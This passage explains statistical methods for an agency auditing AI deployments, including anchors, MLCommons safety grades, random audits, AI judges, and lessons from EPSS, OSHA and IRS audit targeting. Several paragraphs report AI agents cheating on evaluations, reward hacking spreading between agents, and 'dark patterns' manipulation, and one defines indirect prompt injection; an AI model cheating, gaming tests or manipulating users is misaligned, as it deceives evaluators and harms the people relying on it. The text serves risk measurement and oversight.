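Both columns give the same ranking, but a company choosing an agent would draw very different conclusions from them. Suppose it gives Gemini 4 Neon ten tasks like those in the test, and cheating on one task doesn't affect the others. At a rate of 8.0%, the agent has a 57% chance of cheating at least once, compared with 8% at a rate of 0.8%.

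A ranking can also hide a problem that every system has. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's tests of what models can do. All five models it tested on cybersecurity tried to cheat, GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If the five were ranked for honesty, the best behaved would come first even though it also tried to cheat.

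The agency with forty deployments has no table of rates for serious faults. Its fitted risk scores can't replace one, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the model's predictions. To estimate the shared risk level, the agency can include anchors (reference systems with known fault rates) in the comparisons, audit some deployments at random, ask assessors how many times more likely one fault is than another, or collect ratings as well as comparisons.

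### Anchors

An anchor's fault rate has to come from many similar deployments, because a single deployment either has a serious fault or doesn't. Suppose 500 companies use the same booking assistant in the same way, and ten of those deployments had a serious fault last year, a rate of 2%. Another 200 companies use a coding agent, and 24 of those deployments had a serious fault, a rate of 12%.

The agency writes a file on a typical example of each, under the same headings as its forty real files. It mixes the two files into the comparisons without telling the assessors which they are, then fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts. Suppose the booking assistant gets a risk score of −1 and the coding agent a score of +1. The agency can now link scores to probabilities with a straight line:

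log odds of a fault = *a* + *b* × risk score

The log odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a fault. Using them keeps every probability between 0 and 1. They are −3.89 for the anchor at 2% and −1.99 for the anchor at 12%. The log odds rise by 1.90 over two points of risk score, so *b* is 0.95. The value of *a* is −2.94, the log odds halfway between the anchors, where the score is 0.

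| Risk score | Log odds | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (booking assistant) | −3.89 | 2% |
| 0 | −2.94 | 5% |
| 1 (coding agent) | −1.99 | 12% |
| 1.5 | −1.52 | 18% |
| 2 | −1.04 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 70% |

The agency needs two anchors because the line has two unknowns, and with only one anchor it would have to guess *b*. *b* converts differences between risk scores into differences in the odds of a fault, and the size of those score differences depends on how consistently the assessors judge. A more consistent panel might have put the anchors at −3 and +3, in which case *b* would be 0.32 and a deployment halfway between the anchors would still get 5%.

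Anchors also let the agency compare years. Next year the agency puts the same two files among the new deployments and sets the scale so that they score −1 and +1 again. Suppose the new deployments rank in the same order as this year's, but each scores 1.5 higher. The middle one's score rises from 0 to 1.5, and its probability of a fault rises from 5% to 18%. Without anchors, an analyst would probably set the average score to zero each year, and the two lists would look identical.

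### How anchors mislead

In that example the new deployments were riskier than the old reference systems, so comparing the two showed the rise in risk. The comparison can't show a rise that also affects the reference systems. The earlier attack, which multiplied the odds of a fault by 7.39 everywhere, would leave the assessors' verdicts unchanged, so the formula would give the same probabilities. To detect the rise, the agency has to measure the reference systems' fault rates again. The new rates would raise *a* by 2, to −0.94, and the fault probability for a deployment with a score of 0 would rise from 5% to 28%.

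Faults can also spread from one AI agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. At those rates, about 4% of all agents would cheat if 5% had a cheating neighbour, and 23% would cheat if half did. An anchor may therefore cheat far less when tested alone than when working in a team. Rejecting the cheat may not bring the rate back down, because 34% of agents still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat.

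The known rates also have to be for the same fault as the ranking. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of Gray Swan's runs, but its rate for "dark patterns", or manipulative tactics, was 30.7%. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, although they cheated more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If an agency ranked deployments by their vulnerability to such attacks but used cheating rates for its anchors, the less vulnerable anchor could have the higher "known" rate. Then *b* would be negative, and the formula would give the most vulnerable deployments the lowest probabilities.

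Even the right rate is only an estimate. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured cheating rate was 4.1%. NIST, the US standards body, warns that its cheating figures show what its current tool detected and may miss some cases. If the agency's records missed half the faults in both anchors, the true rates would be 4% and 24%, and a deployment with a score of 0 would have a 10% chance of a fault instead of 5%.

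Errors grow outside the range between the anchors. Ten faults among 500 booking assistants are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 3.6%. If the true rate is 1%, the line becomes steeper, with *b* at 1.30 and *a* at −3.29. The estimate for a score of 0 falls from 5% to 3.6%, but the estimate for a score of 2 rises from 26% to 33%, even though the only change is that one anchor is safer.

Two anchors can't show whether the line should be straight, either. If a third anchor scored 2 and had a known rate of 15% instead of the predicted 26%, the agency would know that its formula exaggerates the risk of the highest-scoring deployments. So it should look for one anchor that is riskier than nearly all its deployments, one that is safer than nearly all of them, and some in between. Good records of very risky systems may be hard to find, though, because companies tend to fix or withdraw those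 systems.

### Safety grades from a reference model

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that builds AI benchmarks, faced the same problem when it designed safety grades for chatbots. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the options it considered. Fixed limits on the share of unsafe responses would be easy to understand, but there was little evidence for where to set them. Grades by rank would be easy to calculate. However, they would not measure actual risk, would penalise safe systems that happened to rank low, and would depend on how many systems had taken the test. Another option was to express each system's rate of unsafe responses as a multiple of the rate for a *reference model*, a known and fairly good system.

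The consortium combined a fixed limit with reference models. A system got the grade "low risk" for a type of harm if no more than 0.1% of its responses were unsafe. The other four grades depended on how its rate of unsafe responses compared with that of a reference model. For each type of harm, the reference was whichever of three well-performing open models had the highest rate. The grades ranged from "moderate-low", for half the reference rate or less, to "high", for more than four times the reference rate.

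The reference model gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of questions about weapons of mass destruction and 3.0% of questions about sex-related crimes. A system that gave unsafe responses to 1% of both would get "moderate-high" for weapons, at over three times the reference rate, and "moderate-low" for sex-related crimes, at a third of the reference rate. That may be sensible, because help with a weapon can do more damage, but it means the same grade can stand for different rates in different types of harm. Vidgen and colleagues called this version a proof of concept and warned against using it to assess real systems.

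The later version, *AILuminate* (2025), keeps the combination and changes some of the limits.

| Grade | Share of responses that break the benchmark's rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Half the reference rate or less |
| Good | More than half the reference rate, but less than 1.5 times |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times the reference rate, but less than 3 times |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

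The reference now combines the two safest systems among open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons describes "Good" as a competitive level of safety for a general-purpose chatbot given the current state of the art. That helps a buyer choose among the chatbots on sale, but it is less useful to a regulator because the state of the art may not be safe enough. If every system, including the reference, broke the rules ten times as often, the systems graded from Very Good to Poor would keep their grades, and only those graded Excellent could lose theirs.

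A system's grade can also fall because the reference improves. A system that breaks the rules as often as the reference gets a "Good". If next year's reference breaks them half as often, the same system, unchanged, will be at twice the new rate and fall to "Fair". An agency that wants to track the risk level over time would have to keep the old reference in the test or publish the rates alongside the grades. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* advises against relying on the benchmark alone and also recommends assessments by qualified third parties.

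### Random audits beside targeted ones

The agency can also measure the level directly by auditing some deployments at random. It can't estimate the level from its targeted audits, because it chose those deployments for being risky. In the earlier example, five of forty deployments were faulty, and eight targeted audits caught three of them. The fault rate was 37.5% among the audited deployments but 12.5% among all forty.

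The 2024 benchmark gives a real example with far larger numbers. LlamaGuard, an AI model used as a filter, flagged 4.8% of 560,170 responses as unsafe. People then checked 660 flagged and 660 unflagged responses, and judged 358 of the flagged ones and 88 of the unflagged ones to be unsafe. That is 34% of the sample, but flagged responses made up half of the sample and only 4.8% of the full set.

The remedy is to weight each group by its true size. About 54% of the checked responses in the flagged group were unsafe, compared with 13% in the unflagged group. The estimate for all responses is therefore 0.048 × 0.54 + 0.952 × 0.13, or about 15%. This is rough because the sample also favoured the rarer combinations of model and type of harm. Still, it is less than half the rate in the sample and about three times the rate at which LlamaGuard flagged responses. The estimate also casts doubt on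 the reference model's rates, which Vidgen and colleagues obtained from the same filter.

The agency can apply the same correction to each deployment. Before choosing which deployments to audit, it gives every one some chance of being picked. Afterwards, it counts each faulty deployment it finds as 1 divided by that deployment's chance. Suppose it audits the five highest-ranked deployments for certain and draws three more at random from the other thirty-five. Each of the thirty-five has a 3/35 chance of being audited, so each faulty one it finds among them counts as 35/3, or about 11.7, faulty deployments.

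If the agency finds three faults in the top five and none in the random three, its estimate is three faulty deployments out of forty, or 7.5%. If one of the random three is also faulty, the estimate rises to 14.7 deployments, or 37%. The method gives the right answer on average, but with only three random audits, a single year's estimate depends heavily on chance.

Random audits also have a drawback. If the deployments ranked sixth to eighth each have a 20% chance of a fault and the average among the other thirty-five is 5%, the three random audits find 0.45 fewer faults on average than auditing those three would. Tax authorities accept a similar drawback when they audit some taxpayers at random. In return, the agency may discover a kind of fault that its ranking does not capture at all.

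### What a clean result proves

Suppose the agency uses all eight audits on randomly chosen deployments and finds no faults. If a share *p* of deployments is faulty, the chance of eight clean audits is about (1 − *p*)⁸. That chance is 5% when *p* is 31%, so the result is compatible with any rate up to 31% at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Random audits, all clean | Highest fault rate still possible (95% confidence) |
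|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

For more than about twenty audits, dividing 3 by the number of audits gives nearly the same answer.

The table assumes a large population. With only forty deployments, each clean audit leaves one fewer that could be faulty, so the agency learns a little more from it. Eight clean audits are then consistent with up to 11 faulty deployments out of forty, or 27.5%. To be 95% sure that no more than two of the forty are faulty, the agency would need 25 clean random audits, which is over three times its budget.

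Clean audits are weaker evidence when audits can miss faults. If an audit finds a fault only half the time, the fault rate could still be as high as 62% after eight clean audits. Clean audits are also weaker evidence when faults have a shared cause. Fifty-nine clean audits of deployments that all run on the same model may be little better than one clean audit of that model, so an agency should draw its random sample from as many different models as it can.

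The agency could also pool results from several years. Three random audits a year add up to fifteen after five years, enough to rule out a rate above 18% if all are clean. But this assumes the level stayed the same for five years, and the agency started the random audits partly to find out whether it changes.

Eight clean audits of the *highest-ranked* deployments are more reassuring than eight clean audits of random ones if the ranking is good. But if the real danger is ranked lower down, they provide almost no evidence about the other thirty-two deployments.

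### Dividing random audits between groups

An agency can make random audits more precise by sorting its deployments into groups, sampling at random within each and weighting the results by group size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this on AI models' answers to exam questions, grouped by how confident the model was in each answer. The confidence figures were often badly wrong, but this didn't bias the results because the method uses them only to form groups. An agency can likewise form groups from a ranking without probabilities.

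Choi and colleagues knew the right answer to every question, so they could simulate checking only 200 of GPT-5.5's answers, repeat the simulation 5,000 times and measure how far each estimate was from the model's true accuracy of 80.54%. The typical error was 2.46 percentage points when they divided the checks among the groups in proportion to size, and 4.56 points when every group got the same number. Equal shares put too many checks on confidence levels that the model rarely used and left too few for the common ones. The ideal division, which requires knowing in advance how much each group varies, reduced the error only to 2.41 points.

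Proportional shares aren't always better. Suppose the agency has a high-risk group of ten deployments, three of them faulty, and a low-risk group of thirty, one of them faulty. If it splits eight random audits in proportion to group size, with two in the high-risk group and six in the low-risk group, its estimate of the overall fault rate has a typical error of about 9.1 percentage points. Four audits in each group reduce that to 7.9 points, because results vary more in the high-risk group and extra audits there help more. The true rate is 10%, so with either split the estimate could easily be off by almost as much as the rate itself.

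All these calculations require random selection. Choi and colleagues also work out what partial checks can prove without it, by assuming nothing about the unchecked cases. If the agency audits eight of its forty deployments and finds three of them faulty, it knows for certain only that between 3 and 35 of the forty are faulty.

An AI judge might seem a cheaper way to find the level, since it can examine every deployment. Its raw count needs correcting for its own mistakes:

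true fault rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of faults caught − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 20% of deployments, catches 80% of faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound deployments. The true fault rate is then 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or 14%. With a false-alarm rate of 15% it would be under 8%, and with a false-alarm rate of 5% it would be 20%. The agency therefore has to know the judge's error rates precisely, which requires people to check many cases.

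Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which made 56 pairs of judge and model. Using the judge required fewer human checks than sampling answers at random in only six pairs, even if the judge's work was unlimited and free. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but measuring its errors well enough would take about four times as many human checks as random sampling. On a second benchmark, which included images, no pair saved any checks. An AI judge can still be very useful for ranking deployments, but an agency with no record of the judge's errors shouldn't expect to use it to estimate the shared risk level with few human checks.

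### Asking how many times likelier

Assessors who dislike stating probabilities may still be willing to say that one event is twice as likely as another. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities through Pair-wise Comparisons* tested in two studies whether such ratios can be turned into accurate probabilities. In one, people judged combinations of everyday events, such as a sunny day together with a rise in the stock market. In the other, they first learned how often pairs of events occurred. In both studies, probabilities calculated from the ratios were significantly more accurate than those people stated directly.

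The calculation can still be used when an assessor's answers are slightly inconsistent. Suppose the bank has had an outage, and exactly one of three things caused it. An assessor thinks the coding agent is twice as likely to be the cause as a network failure, the network failure three times as likely as an engineer's mistake, and the agent four times as likely as the engineer's mistake, though the first two answers imply six. For each cause, the analyst takes the geometric mean of its ratios to all three causes, including itself.

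| Cause | Ratios to agent, network and engineer | Geometric mean | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 1, 2, 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Network failure | 1/2, 1, 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Engineer's mistake | 1/4, 1/3, 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

Dividing each mean by the sum of the means, 3.58, gives the probabilities. This last step works only because exactly one of the causes must be correct.

A fault in one deployment doesn't rule out faults in others, and applying the last step to all forty would mean assuming that, on average, exactly one of them has a serious fault each year. In Vaid's experiments, a fault in one agent made faults in its neighbours much more likely, which suggests how wrong this assumption could be.

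The agency could make the outcomes mutually exclusive by asking which deployment will have the first serious fault of the year and including "none of them" as an outcome. The probabilities must then add up to 100%, but the risk level depends entirely on how likely the assessors think "none of them" is. An assessor who thinks it twice as likely as all the other outcomes combined is estimating a one-in-three chance of at least one fault, so this method still requires her to estimate a probability.

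Ratios are more useful with an anchor. If an assessor thinks a fault in the hospital assistant is half as likely as one in the anchor with a 12% rate, her estimate for the hospital assistant is 6%. Because she gives the ratio herself, the agency doesn't need a second anchor to find *b*. She should compare each deployment directly with the anchor, because a chain of ratios multiplies her errors, as it did for the Swedish security researchers.

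### Comparisons and ratings in one model

Another option is to ask assessors for both ratings and comparisons and fit one model to both. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, propose a model that treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. Each deployment has a score, and the imaginary item's score is a threshold that the model estimates from the data. A comparison between two deployments depends on the difference between their scores, as usual, and a rating of one deployment depends on the difference between its score and the threshold.

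Suppose assessors rate each deployment as "worrying" or "not worrying", and the fitted threshold is 0.5. A coding agent with a score of 1.5 is one point above the threshold, so on the Bradley–Terry scale an assessor would call it worrying about 73% of the time. Because every rating refers to the same threshold, ratings also put deployments that nobody has compared with each other on the same scale. They could do this for the financial and medical deployments even if each assessor compared systems in only one sector.

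Fageot and colleagues tested the model on simulated data with known true scores. With a fixed budget, collecting both ratings and comparisons gave better results than collecting only one kind when the order of the top items mattered most and the comparisons went mainly to those items. Ratings are quick but tend to bunch at the top of the scale, where comparisons can separate the items. This is another reason for the agency to rate all forty deployments first and save comparisons for those near the top.

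The model also has some protection against odd answers. Raising a deployment's rating never lowers its score relative to the threshold, and Fageot and colleagues prove a limit on how far a single answer can move the scores. But the model uses one threshold for all assessors, so differences in how harshly they rate can distort the scores unless each assessor rates all forty deployments.

However, the threshold only marks the score at which assessors are equally likely to call a deployment worrying or not, and the chance of a fault at that score could be 1% or 20%. To tie the threshold to a specific probability, the agency could replace "Is this worrying?" with "Is the chance of a serious fault this year above 5%?" It could then ask the same question with 1% and fit a second threshold. Together, the two thresholds would determine *a* and *b*. If the 5% threshold came out at a score of 0 and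 the 1% threshold at −2, for instance, *b* would be 0.83 and *a* would be −2.94.

These thresholds would depend on the assessors' beliefs, though, whereas real anchors come from records of faults. If the assessors all thought AI systems were safer than they are, they would answer "below 5%" too often and push both thresholds up the scale. The agency would then underestimate the risk of all forty deployments. More ratings or comparisons from the same people wouldn't correct the error, but enough random audits eventually would.

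## What tax, workplace-safety and software-security triage has shown

Tax services, workplace inspectors and software-security teams also have far more cases than they can examine. Researchers in all three fields have used later outcomes to test ways of choosing cases. They have tested statistical scores more often than expert judgments, so their results are better evidence about what to predict than about whether assessors should compare cases or estimate probabilities.

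### Software flaws

Companies know of more flaws in their software than they can fix. The public list of such flaws grew by 25,068 in 2022, and the typical company fixed about 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains two scores that can help a company decide which flaws to fix first.

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how easy it is to exploit and how much damage an attacker could do. A flaw is easier to exploit, for instance, if an attacker can reach it over the internet and doesn't need a password. The widely used base score stays the same when attackers start to exploit the flaw. EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw within 30 days. A machine-learning model recalculates this probability daily from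 information such as the flaw's age, published attack code and mentions online.

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, tested the third version of EPSS, which they had built. They trained it on data up to the end of October 2022 and used it to score about 192,000 flaws as of 1 December. Over the next 30 days, they recorded attempts to exploit almost 8,000 of the flaws, or about 4%.

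| Which flaws to fix | Share of all flaws | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of fixed flaws that attackers tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | About 6% |
| EPSS version 3 of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% | About 46% |
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Highest by EPSS version 2 | About 15% | 69.9% | 18.5% |
| Highest by EPSS version 3 | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
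| US government list of flaws already exploited | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

A company using CVSS had to fix 58.1% of flaws to cover about 82% of the exploited ones. A company using EPSS had to fix only an eighth as many for about the same coverage. Fixing 58.1% of flaws at random would have covered 58.1% of the exploited ones, so CVSS did better than chance, but not by much.

The government list has a different weakness. More than half of the flaws on it were attacked that month, but it included only 5.9% of all the flaws attacked. An agency that audited only AI deployments with past incidents might similarly choose its audits well but miss most of the danger.

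Newer versions of EPSS save a similar amount of work. Empirical Security, which trains the model, reports in *Introducing EPSS v4* that EPSS cut the share of flaws to fix from 50.7% to 6% while covering about three quarters of the exploited ones. The fifth version came out in June 2026. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking, up from 0.514. Guessing scores about 0.025 on this measure, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

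### The right event or the right kind of number

EPSS predicts exploitation instead of rating severity as CVSS does, uses newer information, and gives a probability. Only the first two differences can explain the saving in the table, because coverage for a given workload depends only on how the flaws are ranked. Similarly, when the number of audits is fixed, the choice of systems to audit depends only on their ranking. The second and third versions of EPSS both give probabilities, but the third covered far more exploited flaws for the same work because it had more data and a better model.

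The test also put CVSS at a disadvantage, because FIRST did not design CVSS for this purpose. CMS's *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, a US government guide, quotes FIRST's warning against using CVSS alone to assess risk. Coverage counts every exploited flaw equally, whether the attack defaces a web page or shuts down a hospital.

The probabilities become useful when a company has to combine risks. Suppose one server has twenty flaws, each with a 2% chance of exploitation, and another has a single flaw with a 20% chance. If the flaws are independent, the first server has a 33% chance that attackers try at least one of them, so it is riskier even though the other server has the highest-ranked flaw. An agency could combine the risks of a company's many AI deployments in the same way.

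Such sums need calibrated probabilities, and those from EPSS seem to be well calibrated. When Jacobs and colleagues plotted its predictions against outcomes, the line was close to perfect calibration. The predictions had a Brier score of 0.016, while giving every flaw the same 4% probability would have scored about 0.04.

But a probability depends on how people record the event. The fourth version of EPSS began counting malware activity and attacks detected on individual computers. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, which compares effort with coverage, notes that the same probability threshold then led to a different workload, probably because the underlying data had changed. If an AI agency widened its definition of a serious fault, a rule such as "audit everything above 5%" would also select a different number of deployments.

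### Objections to EPSS

EPSS does not measure how much harm an attack would do or whether a particular company has protected itself. FIRST warns in *What is EPSS?* against treating the number as a risk score. Defenders often combine EPSS with CVSS, as *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes, but multiplying the two doesn't give expected harm. A CVSS score of 10 doesn't mean twice the damage of a 5. CVSS also already includes how easy a flaw is to exploit, so the product would count that twice.

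EPSS also predicts a broader event than most companies care about. It includes failed attempts and attempts on systems that don't have the flaw. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of exploited flaws never appear in more than 0.02% of organisations. A company can therefore see a high score because attackers are active at other organisations.

The sensors that record attacks mostly monitor internet-connected networks, and they detect only the attacks they are programmed to detect. They are worse at detecting attacks on medical devices or factory equipment. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, argued that the second version of EPSS applies much more narrowly than people expect. It developed an alternative, SSVC, which leads each user to a decision instead of a score. A software maker and a hospital would consider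 different factors when deciding how to handle the same flaw.

Outsiders also can't fully check EPSS, because FIRST does not share its data, model or code, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out. But the scores are public, so anyone with independent records of attacks can test them.

The main lesson for AI deployments is to check that a score predicts the event the agency wants to prevent. A formula that scores an agent by its tools and permissions is more like CVSS than EPSS, because it describes what could go wrong without estimating how likely it is. Variables about published attack code were the strongest group of predictors in EPSS, so the agency might add to its formula whether anyone has published a working attack on the model a deployment uses.

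However, the agency can't copy EPSS's statistical model. EPSS was trained on 6.4 million records of exploitation, covering more than 12,000 flaws, and gets new results every day, while the agency has forty deployments and perhaps a few serious faults a year. A developer can also change an AI deployment completely by updating its model, whereas a software flaw stays much the same even as attackers' interest in it changes.

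### Workplace inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the roughly 8 million workplaces they oversee. Under a programme that ran from 1999 to 2014, OSHA each year listed about 3,500 workplaces that had the highest injury rates two years earlier, followed by about 7,000 with the next-highest rates. Local offices that couldn't inspect a whole list used software to pick workplaces from it at random.

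Because this lottery chose among workplaces with similarly bad records, later differences between those OSHA picked and those it passed over were probably due to the inspections. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries (those that kept someone off work) over five years, a fall of 9%.

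The true effect may be smaller. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports a 4% fall among inspected workplaces in the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance. That result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The published figure also tries to correct for workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected in a later year, which may explain much of the gap.

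Johnson and colleagues then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have averted if it had done the same number of inspections but at different workplaces. One machine-learning model predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another predicted how many an inspection would prevent. Both used information such as industry, size, past injuries and earlier inspections. They trained the models on half of the lottery workplaces, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 250 random splits. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results.

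| Workplaces to inspect | Injuries averted, compared with OSHA's programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries in the past | 1.9 times as many |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest predicted benefit from inspection | 2.2 times as many |

The simplest rule, using a four-year average of injury rates, achieved most of the gain. Conversable Economist explains that injury rates vary a lot from year to year, so one bad year could put a fairly safe workplace on OSHA's list, while the average is more likely to reveal a lasting problem.

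Workplace size probably matters too, because OSHA listed workplaces by injuries per 100 workers while the models predicted total injuries. A workshop with 50 workers and 10 injuries per 100 workers has five injuries a year, while a factory with 1,000 workers and a rate of 5 has fifty. If an inspection prevents 9% of injuries at either, it prevents ten times as many at the factory. An agency that ranks AI deployments by faults per thousand uses could make the same mistake as OSHA and overlook a fairly reliable system with millions of users.

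The last two rows of the table compare risk with audit value, and the difference is small. It reversed when Johnson and colleagues looked only at the lists from 2007 to 2010. In those years, choosing a workplace with the most predicted injuries prevented 0.8 to 1.0 injuries a year, depending on the training data, while choosing one with the largest predicted benefit prevented 0.6 to 0.7. These estimates are too uncertain to show that either rule is better.

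Ranking workplaces by how much an inspection would help may have added so little because inspections helped most where there were the most injuries to prevent, which would make that ranking similar to one based on predicted injuries. Benefits are also harder to predict than injuries, since nobody can observe the same workplace in the same year both with and without an inspection. An agency auditing AI systems has more reason to expect the two rankings to differ, because some developers can fix a fault in a day and others can't fix it at all. But it would have even less data on where audits help.

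The agency could copy OSHA's lottery with almost no extra work. If twelve deployments are about equally risky and only six audits remain, drawing lots would be fair and would let the agency learn whether audits reduce faults. But with so few cases a year, it would need to pool results with other agencies or wait a long time.

OSHA also had much better data. Workplaces that it didn't pick still averaged 4.6 serious injuries a year, and their past injuries were a good guide to later ones. Few AI deployments have such a record, and an AI audit agency that counted near misses instead of serious faults would depend on what companies choose to report. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) warns that choosing workplaces by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that follow all the rules and misses dangerous ones that report their injuries inaccurately.

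### Tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs targeted audits to look for underpaid tax in returns that seem suspicious. It also picks about 15,000 returns a year at random, with set numbers from different groups of taxpayers, and checks them almost line by line.

The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which it recently put at $441 billion. The audits can also reveal new kinds of underpayment, and they supply the data for the formula that helps choose targeted audits. Without them, that data would come only from returns that already looked suspicious.

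These benefits cost revenue and burden people who have paid what they owe. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure underpayment. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014, so the underpayment on every return was already known. In each simulated year, a method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and a model then used the results to predict underpayment in later years.

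The simplest method chose the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. A second chose some returns this way and others at random. A third used a *graded lottery*, which sorted returns into groups by predicted underpayment and gave the riskier groups a higher chance of an audit. Recording those chances made it possible to weight the results and estimate underpayment among all taxpayers. An agency can make similar estimates from random audits of AI deployments.

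| Method | Underpaid tax found | Systematic error in estimated underpayment | Typical random error | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions and some random returns | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Graded lottery | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

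The first three methods all found more than three times as much underpaid tax as random selection, and the differences among them could be due to chance. Random audits were much more likely to find nothing wrong. But without any random selection, the estimate of underpayment was badly biased. Replacing about a tenth of the targeted audits with random ones removed more than half of the bias.

Henderson and colleagues favour the graded lottery because its estimate is right on average, which US public bodies often require. The estimate for a single year could still be far off. Combining the two kinds of error, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gives a total of about 25% for the graded lottery and 10% for the second method. An agency that needs one good estimate this year might reasonably prefer the second method, but it would have to trust a model that could be wrong in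 ways nobody has noticed.

Another method in the study gave extra priority to returns whose underpayment the model was unsure about. It selected more high-income people for audit but didn't uncover more unpaid tax. AI regulators who plan to look hardest at the companies they understand least may likewise not find more problems, although they may still learn something from those audits.

The share of audits that find a problem can also be a poor goal. Conversable Economist describes a hypothetical set of ten audits of people with incomes above $10 million, in which nine find nothing and the tenth brings in $500,000. An auditor seeking a high success rate would choose simpler cases involving much less money. An AI agency that judged its staff by how many faults they found might likewise send them to audit the airline's assistant instead of the bank's coding agent.

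The idea of keeping some random audits applies easily to AI, but the resulting estimates would be less precise. Even with 600 audits a year, the graded lottery had a typical error of about a quarter of the true figure, and the AI agency has only eight audits a year. A tax audit also produces a dollar amount, which gives a predictive model more information than a verdict of faulty or sound. Henderson and colleagues assumed a delay of a year before results could improve the next selection. That works for tax returns, but a company may have replaced the audited AI model by then.

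### How companies respond to being scored or ranked

A company that knows the cut-off has a reason to stay just below it, and can do so by becoming safer or by adjusting what it reports. A developer can easily stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations by planning a model that uses slightly fewer.

OSHA's lists can be used to test whether employers adjust their figures to avoid inspection. A workplace just above the cut-off for the first list was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next than one just below it. If employers had been adjusting their figures, unusually many would have reported injury rates slightly under the cut-off. Johnson and colleagues found no sign of that.

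However, OSHA had made its cut-off hard to exploit. The cut-off usually changed each year and applied to injury rates from two years earlier, so employers would have had to guess it long in advance. OSHA also checked a random sample of reports and imposed large fines for inaccurate ones. The result is encouraging for an agency that takes similar precautions, but it doesn't show that companies would ignore a fixed, published threshold.

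Attackers may respond to scores as well. Jacobs and colleagues consider whether attackers might switch to flaws with low EPSS scores, which defenders leave unfixed, or plant misleading information online to change the scores. In 2023 the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers were doing either. An agency that published its list of audits could still show attackers which deployments nobody was examining.

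A deployment's rank also depends on which others are in the pool. If four riskier deployments are added, the one in eighth place falls to twelfth and is no longer audited, even though it is no safer. OSHA's cut-offs had a similar effect because the agency set them to produce a list of a certain length. To get onto the first list, a workplace needed more than 14 injuries per 100 workers in 2002, more than 12 in 2006 and at least 11 in 2008. (These counts include injuries that led to lighter duties or a transfer.) A workplace with a steady rate of 12.5 would have been off the list in 2002 and on it in 2006 and 2008. For EPSS, FIRST's *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning* recommends quoting a flaw's probability rather than its percentile, which is a kind of rank.

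On the other hand, this dependence on others can push companies to improve. A company can stop improving once it meets a fixed standard. If the eight highest-risk companies are audited instead, the one in eighth place can avoid an audit by becoming safer than the one in ninth, which then has a reason to improve too. This incentive is strongest near the cut-off and weak for a company in first or fortieth place. Ranking could also discourage companies from sharing safety methods with rivals, and if they all halved their risk, the same eight would still be audited.

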